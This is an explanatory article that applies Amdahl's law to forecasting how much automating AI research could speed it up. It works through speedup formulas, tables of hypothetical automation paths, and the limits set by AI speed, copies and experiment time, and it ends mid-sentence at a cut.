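# Why the Amdahl speedup curve stays flat until research is almost fully automated

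## What is Amdahl's law, and what does it say about automating AI research?

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a job. The part that does not speed up sets a minimum on the total time, however fast the rest becomes. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Forecasters now apply it to AI research, where AI systems write much of the code and run some of the experiments while people still choose the problems and judge the results.

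Better AI can speed up AI research, and faster research produces better AI sooner. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the most troubling scenarios for automated research to this feedback loop, because AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Amdahl's law is relevant to when the loop would start to matter. On a plain reading, automating the first half of research only doubles its speed, and most of the acceleration comes when the last few per cent is automated.

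### From parallel computers to a formula

Amdahl (1967) argued against colleagues who expected the next large gains in computing to come from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on "housekeeping", the management of data. This work appeared to need one step after another, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve the housekeeping, but that a cut to one third was highly improbable. Even with a separate processor for the housekeeping, the whole job would run at most five to seven times faster. Out of 100 units of time, halving the housekeeping leaves 20, so the job would run five times faster if everything else took no time at all. A cut to one third would leave about 13 units, a factor of seven and a half. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel speed was wasted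 unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but a short example shows how the formula now named after him works. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and a machine can do eight hours of that work four times as fast. The machine finishes its part in two hours, and the person still spends two hours on the rest. The job now takes four hours instead of ten, so it runs 2.5 times faster.

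For the general case, let $f$ be the automated share, the fraction of the old working time that went on tasks the machine now does, and let $s$ be the AI speed factor, the number of times faster than people it does them. If the old job took one unit of time, the new one takes $1-f$ for the human part plus $f/s$ for the machine's part. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

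As $s$ grows, the term $f/s$ shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of $1/(1-f)$. In the ten-hour job that ceiling is five, because the person still needs two hours however fast the machine works. A real AI system takes some time to do its part, so the actual speedup is below the ceiling.

| Automated share ($f$) | Human time left from a ten-hour job | Ceiling on the speedup, $1/(1-f)$ |
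|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 hours | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 hours | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 hour | 10 |
| 0.95 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| 0.99 | 6 minutes | 100 |

The ceiling on the speedup depends only on the share of work left to humans, $1-f$, and doubles each time that share halves. In a ten-hour job, going from no automation to 50% cuts the human part from ten hours to five, and going from 90% to 95% cuts it from one hour to thirty minutes. Both steps double the ceiling, although the first requires automating another fifty percentage points of the work and the second only five.

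The curve stays nearly flat until $f$ is close to 1. The first percentage point of automation adds about 0.01 to the maximum speedup. One more point adds about 0.04 at $f = 0.5$ and about 1.1 at $f = 0.9$, and going from 98% to 99% raises the maximum from 50 to 100. At full automation, $f = 1$, no human time remains, so only the AI's speed limits the job.

### AI research as a list of tasks

To apply the formula to AI research, one has to divide the research into parts. Toner and colleagues divide it by the two main roles at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch the experiments for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database of jobs and their tasks, lists more than sixty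 tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

These parts take very different amounts of time. Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their accounts suggested that they spent relatively little time forming hypotheses and planning, and that even senior researchers spent far more time coding and debugging. The interviewees regarded both kinds of work as crucial.

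Suppose a researcher spends 20 of 40 hours a week coding and four hours on each of five other tasks: choosing directions, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results and communicating with colleagues. If AI takes over the coding and does it in negligible time, $f$ is 0.5 and the researcher gets through projects twice as fast. If AI also runs the experiments, $f$ is 0.6 and the speedup is 2.5. Adding the analysis raises $f$ to 0.7 and the speedup to 3.3. If AI then also designs the experiments and handles the communication, $f$ reaches 0.9 and the speedup is 10, with the researcher spending the whole week choosing directions for what used to be ten weeks of work. Automating those last two tasks, which took eight hours a week, triples the speedup, while automating 20 hours of coding only doubled it. The last two tasks have the larger effect only because, by then, they make up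 eight of the 12 hours of work that AI hasn't taken over.

The same formula follows from considering staff instead of hours. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is a February 2026 research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In it, METR's Thomas Kwa starts with a fixed amount of human labour, $L$, spread over all research tasks. When AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the tasks, the same people move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets $L/(1-f)$. Kwa guesses that $f$ was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would mean a speedup between 1.33 and 2.

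Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) mentions Amdahl's law and gives an example from inside the company. As AI increased the amount of code moving through the company, human review became a new bottleneck.

Amdahl's law doesn't determine how $f$, the fraction of work that is automated, will change over time. Toner and colleagues describe an "Amdahl's law model" in which AI automates coding and experiments but never learns to devise whole research programmes, so people stay closely involved and progress stays manageable. They also describe a "productivity-multiplier model", in which AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the work and the productivity boost grows to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times. The formula $1/(1-f)$ is consistent with both models. If $f$ stays at 0.8, the speedup can never exceed 5 times, but if $f$ rises to 0.9, 0.99 and then 0.999, the limit rises to 10, 100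 and then 1,000 times. Amdahl thought it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome the next bottleneck, since an easy one would already have been removed, but he added that they had so far overcome each one in turn.

### What the mapping assumes

Amdahl's law describes a computer program with a fixed list of instructions well, but it applies to a research laboratory only under some assumptions. Much of the later argument depends on those assumptions.

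1. *Research needs every task, and more of one cannot make up for less of another.* Kwa builds this into METR's model as zero substitution between tasks and describes it as deliberately conservative. If a laboratory can run a great many cheap experiments in place of thinking hard about which one to run, the ceiling rises.

2. *The mix of work stays the same.* Each unit of progress must keep requiring the same proportions of coding, analysis and so on. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make; a share computed from the old list of tasks would then be too high. The error can also run the other way. Epoch AI's example is the memo that summarises an experiment's results, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of communicating with one another.

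3. *People whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well.* For one researcher who does everything in turn, this happens by itself. For an organisation with specialists it may not. Take a laboratory where 80 people write code and 20 choose directions. AI takes over all the coding. If the 80 can all choose directions as well as the 20, the laboratory has five times as many people on the remaining work and runs five times faster. If only 40 of them can, it runs three times faster, and if none can, it runs no faster than before.

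4. *The automated share counts each task by the human time it took before automation.* The number of tasks is the wrong measure: AI that handles thirty of the sixty tasks on Epoch AI's list has reached $f = 0.5$ only if those thirty used to fill half of everyone's time. Importance is the wrong measure too, since by Owen's account a good hypothesis may be vital to a project and still take an afternoon. Nor will a survey of how people spend their time today give the answer, because people spend no time on what AI already does alone.

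The list of tasks must also be complete. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 essay by Steve Newman, who later helped organise the Georgetown workshop, criticises forecasters partly for leaving out data cleaning, evaluation design, management of training runs, safety testing, and whatever new activities the field comes to need. An omission hardly matters at low levels of automation. If an overlooked task takes 2% of the time and AI cannot do it, a forecaster who believes that AI does half the work will overestimate the speedup by about 2%. A forecaster who believes that AI does 99% of the work will predict a speedup of 100, when the true speedup will be about 34.

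### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the research

Companies tend to publish figures for code because code is easy to count. Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. For several reasons, it is a mistake to put $f = 0.8$ into the formula on this basis and conclude that research should be running up to five times faster.

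Coding is only part of research. In a later analysis of Anthropic's figures, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent about half their time on code before AI, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If AI had automated 80% of that half, $f$ would be 0.4 and the maximum speedup would be about 1.7 times. If AI had automated all of that half, the maximum would be 2 times.

Lines of code are also a poor guide to hours of work. Imagine a programmer who continues to write 100 lines a day by hand while an AI system adds 400 lines of charts and convenience scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the automated share is zero because AI has taken over none of the work that people used to do. The same thing happens in practice to a lesser degree. Anthropic describes over 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the supervising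 engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but by Anthropic's own account this kind of work would not have happened otherwise, so it barely enters $f$. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025, gives code that is easy to produce but has little value as the main reason to expect that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. The post also points out that the percentage depends heavily on the definition. At that time, AI wrote perhaps half of Anthropic's merged code, but closer to 90% of all the code that was of any use, including scripts that people run once and throw away.

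The remaining share also includes the time people spend telling the AI system what to write and checking the results. If an hour of coding turns into ten minutes of instructions and review, AI has automated five sixths of that hour. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a figure for research and development as a whole, but humans supervise the work Claude leads, and their time still counts, so 26% is not $f$ either.

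Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa notes that an eightfold rise would be impossible under strict Amdahl conditions. If coding was half the work and the other half cannot be sped up, then even if coding took no time, people could only double the time they spend on the other half, so a lab that keeps the two in proportion could use only twice as much code. Either much of the new code is worth little, or at least one of the assumptions above does not hold at Anthropic. Kwa thinks verbose and barely useful code explains some of the rise but probably not most of it.

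### Faster research and faster progress

The speedup discussed so far is the research speedup, $S$, which is how many times faster the human and AI labour part of research runs than it would without AI. When people measure it on actual researchers, they usually call it uplift. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities or algorithms improve than they would without AI's help. The two differ because research also needs computing power, and a team that designs and codes experiments ten times faster doesn't automatically have ten times as many chips to run them on.

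Kwa converts a labour speedup into a progress multiplier with a rough rule that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The multiplier is the labour speedup raised to the power 0.55, times the growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a labour speedup of 10 gives a progress multiplier of about 3.5, and a speedup of 100 gives about 13. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times faster, which under the strict form of the law means an automated share of roughly 0.72. The exponents are guesses, and other values would change these numbers a good deal. But with any fixed exponents, each halving of the share not yet automated multiplies progress by the same factor, whether automation rises from 0 to 50% or from 90% to 95%. With Kwa's exponents, that factor is about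 1.46, compared with 2 for the labour speedup.

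## Does a curve that is flat in the automated share stay flat over time?

The Amdahl curve, $1/(1-f)$, is flat for most of its length and then very steep, but its horizontal axis is the automated share $f$, not time. If AI needs thirty years to take over the last tenth of research work, the steep rise in speedup is spread over those thirty years.

To see how the research speedup changes over time, assume that AI does its tasks in negligible time, so that $S = 1/(1-f)$, and let $f$ change with time $t$. Differentiating $S$ and dividing the result by $S$ gives its growth rate:

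$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{1}{1-f}\,\frac{df}{dt}$$

The growth rate of the speedup is the pace of automation, in percentage points a year, divided by the remaining share. At ten points a year, $S$ grows at 20% a year when half the work still needs people and at 100% a year when a tenth does. At one point a year with a tenth remaining, it grows at only 10% a year. (These are instantaneous rates. A quantity that doubles every year has an instantaneous growth rate of 69%.)

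### What counts as abrupt

The shape of a plot is a poor test of whether a change is abrupt. Anything that doubles every year looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge of the plot, even though its growth rate is constant. The bend appears at about the fourth year on a five-year plot, and at about the ninth on a ten-year plot of the same series.

Economists who study explosive growth define it by growth rates instead. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the term for growth ten times faster than is typical of today's advanced economies, and puts the threshold for the world economy at more than 30% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) distinguishes a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which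 output becomes infinite by some finite date.

A similar definition works for AI research. The acceleration starts abruptly if the growth rate of $S$ rises at least tenfold within a year and ends above 100% a year. A rise from 30% to 300% would qualify, because a speedup that had taken more than two years to double would then double in under three months. The factor of ten is a convention, but using a smaller one would not change how the three examples that follow are classified.

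The tenfold test gives the same result for the progress multiplier as for the research speedup $S$. If computing power is constant and the multiplier is $S$ raised to a fixed power, such as the 0.55 in Kwa's rough rule, the multiplier's growth rate is that power times the growth rate of $S$. The multiplier's growth rate therefore rises tenfold whenever the growth rate of $S$ does.

### Three paths from the same starting point

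Suppose AI does half of research work today, so $f = 0.5$ and $S = 2$. The table shows three possible paths from there, calculated from the formula as worked examples, not forecasts. On the first path, AI's share of the work rises by ten percentage points every year. On the second, the share not yet automated halves every year. On the third, the automated share levels off at 95%, with the gap between $f$ and 0.95 halving every year.

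| Year | Ten points a year: $f$ | $S$ | Remaining share halves: $f$ | $S$ | Levels off at 95%: $f$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.88 | 8 | 0.84 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.94 | 16 | 0.89 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.97 | 32 | 0.92 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 1.00 | no limit | 0.98 | 64 | 0.94 | 15.6 |

If the automated share rises by a steady ten percentage points a year, the speedup still rises abruptly near the end. It takes four years to go from 2 to 10, reaches 100 at 4.9 years and diverges at year five. Its growth rate is 20% a year at the start, 100% after four years and 1,000% at 4.9 years.

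At full automation, the AI speed factor $s$ sets the limit, so $S$ would jump to $s$ at year five rather than become infinite. Such divergences appear in many models of AI progress, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to become infinite. He treats the divergence as a date before which something the model leaves out must take over. The curve may still fit well over a very large range of capabilities before that happens.

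A constant ten points a year is also a strong assumption. In the first year AI automates a fifth of the work that people still do, in the fourth year half of it, and in the fifth year all of it. If the remaining tasks are also the hardest to automate, AI has to improve faster and faster to keep up that pace. But a laboratory gains more from automating a task when few others remain, so it has reason to put more effort into the last ones.

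**Halving the remaining share.** If the share left to humans halves each year, $S$ doubles each year, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and so on. AI takes over fewer percentage points each year (25, then 12.5, then about 6), and $f$ passes 99.9% in year nine. The continuous growth rate of $S$ is 69% a year at both $f = 0.5$ and $f = 0.999$. The growth is therefore never abrupt by the definition above, although research ends up running a thousand times faster.

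Aghion and colleagues analyse this case for a whole economy. In their model, tasks complement one another, and a constant fraction of the tasks that still need people becomes automated each year. The economy then grows at a steady exponential rate while the automated share climbs towards 100%. They also apply the idea to research, where the total number of researchers is fixed but the number per remaining task grows exponentially. Because ideas also get harder to find in their equations, this growing research effort only keeps the growth rate of technology constant in the long run.

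This kind of path has some historical precedent. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the share of tasks in US private business that machines performed: 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The gains shrank from 22 percentage points to 17 and then 9, but in each period machines took over about a third of the tasks that people were still doing, which is close to a constant proportional decline. The estimates are rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over, and they weighted all tasks equally rather than by working time. The estimates also describe an economy, which is very different from an AI laboratory.

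Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes a mechanism that would produce the same pattern in AI research. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, measured by how long a skilled person takes. He sets this limit at METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. He also assumes that the hours spent on long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which means that the same fraction of the hours spent on tasks above any given length goes to tasks more than twice that length. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which he estimates at 60%. His range for the shape of the distribution implies anything from about 30% to 73%. If horizons also double at regular intervals, the remaining share shrinks at a constant percentage rate. However, the estimate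 comes from the lengths of 96 benchmark tasks rather than records of how researchers spend their time, and length may not be the only thing that makes a task hard for AI.

If the automated share levels off at 95%, the speedup approaches 20 but never passes it. Its growth rate falls from 62% a year at the start to 15% by year five, so the acceleration fades. Aghion and colleagues find a similar result for a one-time increase in automation. When tasks are complements and ideas get harder to find, the increase raises the level of technology but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

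A temporary acceleration can still be large. A laboratory with $S = 20$ does twenty years' worth of research labour in each year it stays at that level. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that a great deal of automation within a brief period could produce a dramatic surge in economic output, even if the surge does not last.

The path that later diverges has the lowest speedup of the three for the first four years. At year four its speedup is 10, compared with 12.8 for the path that levels off and 32 for the path on which the remaining share halves. It overtakes the path that levels off about three months later, and the halving path only about two months before year five. Ranking the three by their speedup at year three or four would therefore put last the path that is highest at year five.

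The table also leaves out an intermediate possibility. Ord shows that a quantity can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a particular date. Suppose the speedup $S$ squares every year, from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. The automated share goes from 50% to 75%, 93.8% and 99.6%, and the growth rate of $S$ doubles every year. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of growth a Type I explosion. Each year gives some warning of the next, but after three years research runs 128 times as fast as at the start.

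### When effective compute drives automation

Forecasting models usually link the automated share, $f$, to AI capability, and then link capability to time. A common measure of capability is effective compute, $C$, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An S-shaped logistic curve is a natural way to relate $f$ to $C$. As $C$ grows, $f$ rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as it approaches 100%.

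Kwa uses this curve in his model for METR, partly because a logistic is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that once AI does more than half of the work, each further unit of capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left.

The logistic assumption is easiest to work with as a ratio of automated work to remaining work:

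$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $C_0$ is the effective compute at which AI does exactly half of the work, and $\beta$ sets how steeply automation responds to more effective compute. The speedup follows in one line, because $1/(1-f)$ equals $1 + f/(1-f)$:

$$S = 1 + \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

The curve no longer has a sharp corner. Apart from the added 1, it is a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute $C$ multiplies the second term by the same factor, however much work AI already does. If $\beta = 0.4$, which is within the range of about 0.24 to 0.67 that Kwa's inputs imply, that factor is 2.5. At $C_0$, $S = 2$. Ten times as much effective compute gives $S = 3.5$, a hundred times gives 7.3, and a thousand times gives 16.8. Automating 99% of the work takes a hundred thousand times $C_0$.

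The response to a small increase in effective compute follows by taking logarithms of $S$ and differentiating:

$$\frac{d \ln S}{d \ln C} = \beta\,\frac{(C/C_0)^{\beta}}{1+(C/C_0)^{\beta}} = \beta f$$

A 1% rise in $C$ therefore raises the speedup by $\beta f$ per cent. With $\beta = 0.4$, the increase is 0.04% when AI does a tenth of the work, 0.2% when it does half, and just under 0.4% when it does nearly all. The effect grows as automation advances, but it only doubles between half and full automation.

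Adding dates requires an assumption about how fast effective compute grows. Kwa's inputs for early 2026 have algorithmic efficiency rising fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If that pace simply continued, a speedup of 2 would become 3.8 after one year, 8.8 after two and 23 after three. Its growth rate would rise from 51% a year towards a maximum of 103%. That is fast, but it is not abrupt. (Faster research would also make the algorithms improve faster, and whether such a loop can sustain itself is a separate question.)

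But a logistic curve doesn't guarantee a gradual onset. With $\beta = 3$ and the same 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, the automated share would go from 5% to 99% within a year, and the growth rate of $S$ would rise from 38% to 760%. With $\beta = 0.4$, the same increase in the automated share takes more than seven years. A value of 3 is far outside Kwa's range, but that range is based on educated guesses. He names the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts.

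### A ceiling slightly above or below 100%

The ordinary logistic curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so some work always remains for people. A small change to the curve removes this property. Multiply the logistic by a ceiling $m$, and stop it at $f = 1$ if it gets that far:

$$f = m\,\frac{(C/C_0)^{\beta}}{1+(C/C_0)^{\beta}}$$

Setting $m = 1.05$ means that AI can do even the last task with a finite amount of effective compute, though an automated share of 105% has no meaning in itself. The share reaches 100% when $(C/C_0)^\beta = 1/(m-1)$, which is 20 for this ceiling. With $\beta = 0.4$, that happens when $C$ is about 1,790 times $C_0$. Setting $m = 0.95$ instead means that AI can never do the last 5% of the work.

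The next table gives the speedup for the three ceilings, again as a worked example with $\beta = 0.4$.

| Effective compute, $C/C_0$ | $S$, ceiling 95% | $S$, ceiling 100% | $S$, ceiling 105% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 13.6 | 40.8 | no limit |

At $C_0$ the automated share is 47.5%, 50% or 52.5%, depending on the curve, and no existing measurement of AI research is precise enough to tell these apart. At a thousand times $C_0$, the largest speedup is almost nine times the smallest. At that point, another 1% of effective compute raises $S$ by 1.9% under the 105% ceiling and by 0.38% under the ordinary logistic. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, the 105% curve would reach full automation a little under three years after the halfway point, and its last year would meet the criterion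 for an abrupt onset. The speedup under the ordinary logistic would be 21 on the same date.

The choice of ceiling is therefore important, but there is little evidence to guide it. The AI Futures Model, the more detailed forecasting model that Kwa simplified, uses 105% as its default for coding. Kwa considers that number somewhat arbitrary and sets his own ceiling at 100% to be conservative.

Jones and Tonetti vary the same assumption for the US economy. In one case, people must always do 3% of the tasks. In another, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the third, machines can do everything by some finite date. When machines improve at the pace that US private business has seen since 1950, growth is indistinguishable across the three cases for the next 75 years, and reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. When all machines improve as fast as they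 have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These are preliminary figures for an economy whose physical and personal services are probably much harder to automate than AI research. But in these results, the ceiling on automation hardly affects growth until the economy comes close to it, and the pace of automation determines how soon that happens.

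Growth can diverge without full automation. In the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, income becomes infinite even if some tasks are always left for people, provided that their share shrinks towards zero. Tadepalli finds the same for AI research. In his model, the remaining share falls as a power of the level of AI technology and never reaches zero, yet progress can keep accelerating if the share shrinks and AI labour becomes cheap, both quickly enough. He therefore asks how fast AI takes over tasks, which is easier to measure than how close it is to taking over all of them.

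Whether the onset is sudden or gradual therefore depends on how $f$ changes over time, not on Amdahl's law alone. Two forecasters who agree on the formula, and agree that AI does half of research work today, can still expect different speedups in four years, such as 10 and 32. The forecaster who expects 10 may also expect an abrupt acceleration a year later, while the other does not.

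## How much do the speed and number of AI workers matter?

On the path where automation rises by ten points a year, the speedup becomes infinite in year five only because AI's tasks take no time in the calculation. Real AI systems take time to write code or analyse a result, and a laboratory has only enough chips to run a limited number of them. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain in any research field therefore depends on how productive AI is at its tasks, as well as on its share of the tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

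### What a finite speed does to the curve

The next table puts the AI speed factor $s$ back into the formula $S = 1/((1-f) + f/s)$. The last column repeats the ceiling for comparison.

| Automated share ($f$) | $s = 2$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 100$ | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

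A finite AI speed lowers the whole curve, but much more when $f$ is high. At $f = 0.5$, AI that works 100 times faster than people gives almost the same speedup as AI that works ten times faster, because people's work takes up nearly all the time in both cases. At $f = 0.99$, the faster AI gives more than five times the speedup of the slower one. At full automation, the speedup equals $s$ instead of going to infinity.

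The curve also bends less when AI is slower at its tasks, because a smaller share of the total gain comes at the very end of automation. With $s = 100$, automating the last percentage point of research raises the speedup from about 50 to 100. With $s = 10$, it adds only about 0.8, and with $s = 2$, about 0.02. The speedup reaches half its maximum when $f = (s-2)/(s-1)$, which is 89% for $s = 10$ and 99% for $s = 100$.

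Once people do little of the work, further gains have to come from faster AI. In the ten-hour job with $f = 0.9$ and $s = 10$, the person needs one hour and the AI needs 54 minutes. Doubling the AI's speed saves 27 minutes and raises the speedup from 5.3 to 6.9. At $f = 0.5$ the same improvement saves 15 minutes out of five and a half hours, and at $f = 1$ it doubles the speedup.

On the path of ten points a year, $s$ has to be at least 91 for the onset to be abrupt by the tenfold test set out earlier. With $s$ fixed at 10, the growth rate of $S$ rises from 47% to 90% a year during the last year before full automation, and then drops to zero. With $s = 100$, it rises from 91% to 990% over the same year.

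Amdahl's law also applies within the automated part, so an average speed across different tasks can be misleading. If AI does half of its work 100 times faster than people and the other half only twice as fast, the simple average is 51. But the slow half takes nearly all of AI's time, so the correct value of $s$ is about 3.9.

### How many copies are enough?

A laboratory can also get more work out of AI by running more copies. Let $K$ be the amount of AI labour per human researcher, measured in human-equivalents, where a copy working at human speed and quality counts as one.

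If AI takes over 90% of the work in a laboratory with 100 researchers, all 100 move to the remaining tasks. Those tasks used to occupy ten people, so they now run ten times faster. The automated tasks used to occupy 90 people, so running them ten times faster as well takes AI labour equivalent to 900 people, or nine per researcher. If the laboratory has AI labour equivalent to 1,800 people, the extra 900 write code and analyse results that the researchers don't have time to use.

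In symbols, automated tasks receive $K/f$ times as much labour as before, and human tasks receive $1/(1-f)$ times as much. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the scarcer kind of labour sets the pace:

$$S = \min\left(\frac{K}{f},\ \frac{1}{1-f}\right)$$

The two terms are equal at $K = f/(1-f)$, and copies beyond that number add nothing unless extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. One human-equivalent per researcher is enough at $f = 0.5$, nine at $f = 0.9$, and 99 at $f = 0.99$. At this number the speedup is $1 + K$, because people and AI together supply $1 + K$ times the labour that people supplied alone, and all of it is in use.

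When copies are scarce, the formula slightly underestimates the speedup, because people can return to tasks that AI can do. Suppose the same laboratory has only 450 human-equivalents of AI labour. If no people work on the automated tasks, those tasks run five times faster than before and hold up everything else. If 45 people return to them, the automated and unautomated tasks both run 5.5 times faster. Tadepalli proves more generally that once the automated share exceeds $K/(1+K)$, a laboratory does best by spreading all its labour evenly over the tasks, and total research effort is then the sum of human and AI labour. With people free to return, the speedup is therefore the smaller of $1/(1-f)$ and $1 + K$.

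With $K$ fixed at 9, the speedup follows the Amdahl curve up to $f = 0.9$ and stays at 10 from there. Automating the last tenth of research then adds nothing to the speedup, because the laboratory only spreads the same AI workers over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains, meaning more research output per unit of computing power, to population growth among AI researchers. His central estimate is that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks rises about 2.5-fold a year, which would multiply $K$ by 2.5 each year on the same chips. The estimate is weak, since published figures for this rate differ by a factor of ten.

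More copies also can't replace an AI that can do more kinds of task. Standard growth models add up all research effort into one quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, extra copies help only on tasks that AI can already do. He still assumes that quantity can make up for quality within a task, which he finds easier to accept than the same assumption about research as a whole.

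The formulas for speed and for copies also assume different schedules. In the formula with $s$, the person and the AI take turns, each waiting while the other works, whereas in the formula with $K$ they work at the same time, perhaps on different projects. At $f = 0.9$, AI labour worth nine people gives a speedup of 5 if they take turns and 10 if neither ever waits. A laboratory can avoid much of the waiting if it has several projects under way, but not if it has a single project in which each step depends on the previous result.

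### Nine copies are not one copy nine times as fast

Nine copies at human speed and one copy at nine times human speed both count as $K = 9$. They are equally useful only if the work divides cleanly into nine parts that can proceed at once.

Suppose AI does all the work on a project, and half of that work can be split among copies while the other half must be done step by step. Amdahl's original argument about processors then applies to the copies. Ten copies finish the project 1.8 times as fast as one, and a million copies finish it just under twice as fast. A single copy that runs ten times as fast finishes it in a tenth of the time, provided that nothing else in the project, such as an experiment, takes a fixed amount of time.

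Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same formula to people who direct AI agents, treating human judgement as the part that cannot be split among more agents. He argues that agents shorten the routine stretches of research, but the insights still have to come one after another. His model is stylised, and he acknowledges that its basic result, that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, follows directly from assuming that a constant fraction of decisions needs a person. He thinks AI that learns during a task is the most likely reason the model would fail.

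Even when AI copies can share the work, adding more of them may bring less than proportional gains, because they may duplicate each other's efforts. Finding an algorithm a second time is worth almost nothing. Growth models represent this by raising research effort to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much progress. The inputs to Kwa's model for METR imply a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 for labour, lower than the 0.55 in his later rule of thumb. With a power of 0.1 to 0.35, ten times the labour would multiply research output by about 1.25 to 2.2. This range reflects duplication but also the smaller gains from extra labour when the computing power for experiments stays the same.

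Larger teams also have more to coordinate. Liang cites Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project raises communication overhead with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. In his model of organisations, the best size for a human team shrinks as agents improve, because each person produces more for the others to keep up with.

Experiments also take time. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a programme of several weeks in which an AI agent searched for better neural network designs. Training runs and queuing for chips took about 90% of the elapsed time. If the agent had done everything else instantly, the programme would have been only about 1.1 times as fast. More chips would have shortened the queue, but running more experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any one of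 them. The research speedup $S$ counts only labour, so this waiting lowers the progress multiplier that a given $S$ produces, not $S$ itself.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI workers as separate possible bottlenecks. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between the two uses, so each extra AI worker leaves fewer chips for the experiments that the workers design.

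### Epoch AI's limit on parallel research

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has built a model based on the difficulty of dividing research among workers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that conventional growth models, even those with diminishing returns, let technology advance at any speed if enough researchers work at once. His counterexample is a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An AI laboratory couldn't skip these rounds by running every possible experiment at once, either. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be two to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to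 store.

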